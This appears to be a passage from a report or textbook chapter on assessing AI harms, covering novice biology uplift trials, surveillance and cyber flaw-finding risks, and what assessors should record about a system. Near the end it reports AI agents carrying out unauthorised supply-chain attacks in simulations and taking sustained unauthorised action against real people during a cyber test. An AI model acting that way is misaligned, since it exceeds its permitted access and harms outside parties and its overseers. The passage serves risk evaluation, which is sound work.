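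A dangerous answer matters most if it helps someone do something they could not otherwise do. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it with the two-group trials of novices described earlier. The group without a model usually still has internet access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, held in summer 2025. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to leading models completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without access, a difference that was not significant.

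Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Novices gained much more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert results. The study had just 57 participants. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the models' best performance.

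The difference between the two studies seemed to support the view that a lack of practical skill would stop most novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) questioned this after a reading of the laboratory participants' conversations with the models. On one task, the models often gave wrong advice before the practical work began. Only 29 of the 77 participants with models started that work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

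An uplift result therefore applies to the models, users and tasks in the trial. It is also slow to obtain. The laboratory study took eight weeks and appeared months later, when newer models were already available. Developers often lack such evidence when they decide how to release a model. According to a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

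### Harm from errors and harm from success

The best-known harms from analytical systems are unfair decisions and surveillance, while those from generative systems are deception, abusive images and dangerous instructions. Some of these harms occur when a system fails, and others occur when it works properly.

| Harm | Typical output | When it happens | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions | Score or label | The system makes more mistakes about some people, or repeats past discrimination | Error rates and outcomes by group |
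| Surveillance | Match or profile | The system correctly identifies people who should have been left alone | Review of who may use it, on whom and why |
| Deception | Text, voice or video | People believe something false | Trials of whether people can tell |
| Abusive images | Pictures or video | The system does what an abusive user asked | Red-teaming of the safeguards |
| Dangerous instructions | Text or code | The instructions work and someone follows them | Red-teaming and uplift trials |

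Better accuracy usually reduces wrongful fraud alerts, but it makes surveillance more effective and dangerous instructions more useful. A face-matching system with equal error rates for every group could still let a government track everyone at a protest. Accuracy tests are therefore not enough to assess the risks of surveillance, even though surveillance is an analytical use.

A chatbot can deceive people by accident or through misuse. It may invent a refund policy and mislead a customer, or a criminal may ask it to write a convincing fake message from a bank. Developers can reduce the first problem by making the model more accurate, but the second requires limits on what the model will do for users.

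### Is generation the more dangerous half?

Some of the most worrying abilities of frontier models are largely analytical, although the table might suggest that the worst dangers come from generation. Finding a security flaw in software, for example, means reading code and deciding whether it contains a mistake that an attacker could use, and the answer might be just "yes" and a line number.

AISI's cyber tests include actions as well as analysis, so they do not measure flaw-finding alone. By late 2025, leading models could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require more than ten years of experience.

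False alarms matter much less to an attacker than to a bank. Suppose a model flags possible flaws in a company's software and, like the fraud detector, is right only 8% of the time. An attacker who can check each alert automatically has about a 98% chance of finding at least one real flaw among 50 independent alerts. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but they have to fix all the serious ones, while an attacker may need only one.

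Profiling people is also analysis. Someone could give a frontier model a stranger's public posts and ask where the person lives, what they earn and how they vote. The reply may be a fluent paragraph, but a stalker or a secret police force would value it for the labels it contains. Building a profiling tool used to take labelled data and a developer, but with a general-purpose model it may take only a prompt.

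Even the biological risk depends partly on analysis. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found included choosing unsuitable materials from a fixed list. AISI also reports that models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which requires working out what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks that test how well models interpret raw laboratory data. The benchmark is meant to help scientists, but the ability it measures could also help a novice whose experiment keeps failing.

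Answers in these tasks can be marked right or wrong, so assessors can borrow methods from analytical AI. They can test a model on unfamiliar programs with known flaws, or on volunteers' profiles. Such tests give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which are more precise than a red team's general impression. They also cover a danger that safeguards might miss, since a filter that looks for harmful text may not flag the line number of a flaw.

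Agents combine analysis and generation with action. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other organisations rely on. The agent has to find a weak point, write code and put it in place, so testing only its analysis or only its code would miss part of the risk.

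### What an assessor should record

To choose suitable tests, an assessor can record the system's task, its output, who acts on the output, the scale of use, and the tools the system can access. The table lists these details for the bank's fraud detector, the police search of custody photographs, and a typical coding agent.

| | Fraud detector | Police face search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
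| Task | Spot fraudulent payments | Identify a person in a photograph | Write, check and run software |
| Output | Score | List of similar faces | Code, reports and actions |
| Who acts on it | An analyst, or software that blocks payments | A trained operator, then an investigator | Often the agent itself |
| Scale of use | A million payments | About 25,000 searches a month | Possibly millions of tasks |
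| Access to tools | None, or the power to block payments | None | Files, the internet and sometimes passwords |

Who or what acts on the output can matter as much as the error rate. If an analyst reviews the fraud detector's alerts, 9,990 false alarms waste a lot of the analyst's time, but if software freezes the account after every alert, they could leave thousands of honest customers unable to pay their rent.

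The number of people wrongly flagged depends on how many are checked as well as on the false-alarm rate. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, according to POST. That many scans would produce about 14 false alerts at the Metropolitan Police's false-alarm rate, and about 46,000 at the fraud detector's rate of 1%.

An AI system's tools determine what it can do before anyone intervenes. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A model that can only return text could have described those actions but not carried them out.

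Risk assessments also need updating. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. If a bank lets its customer-service chatbot transfer money, for example, the model and its benchmark scores stay the same, but the earlier assessment no longer covers the harm a wrong answer can do.
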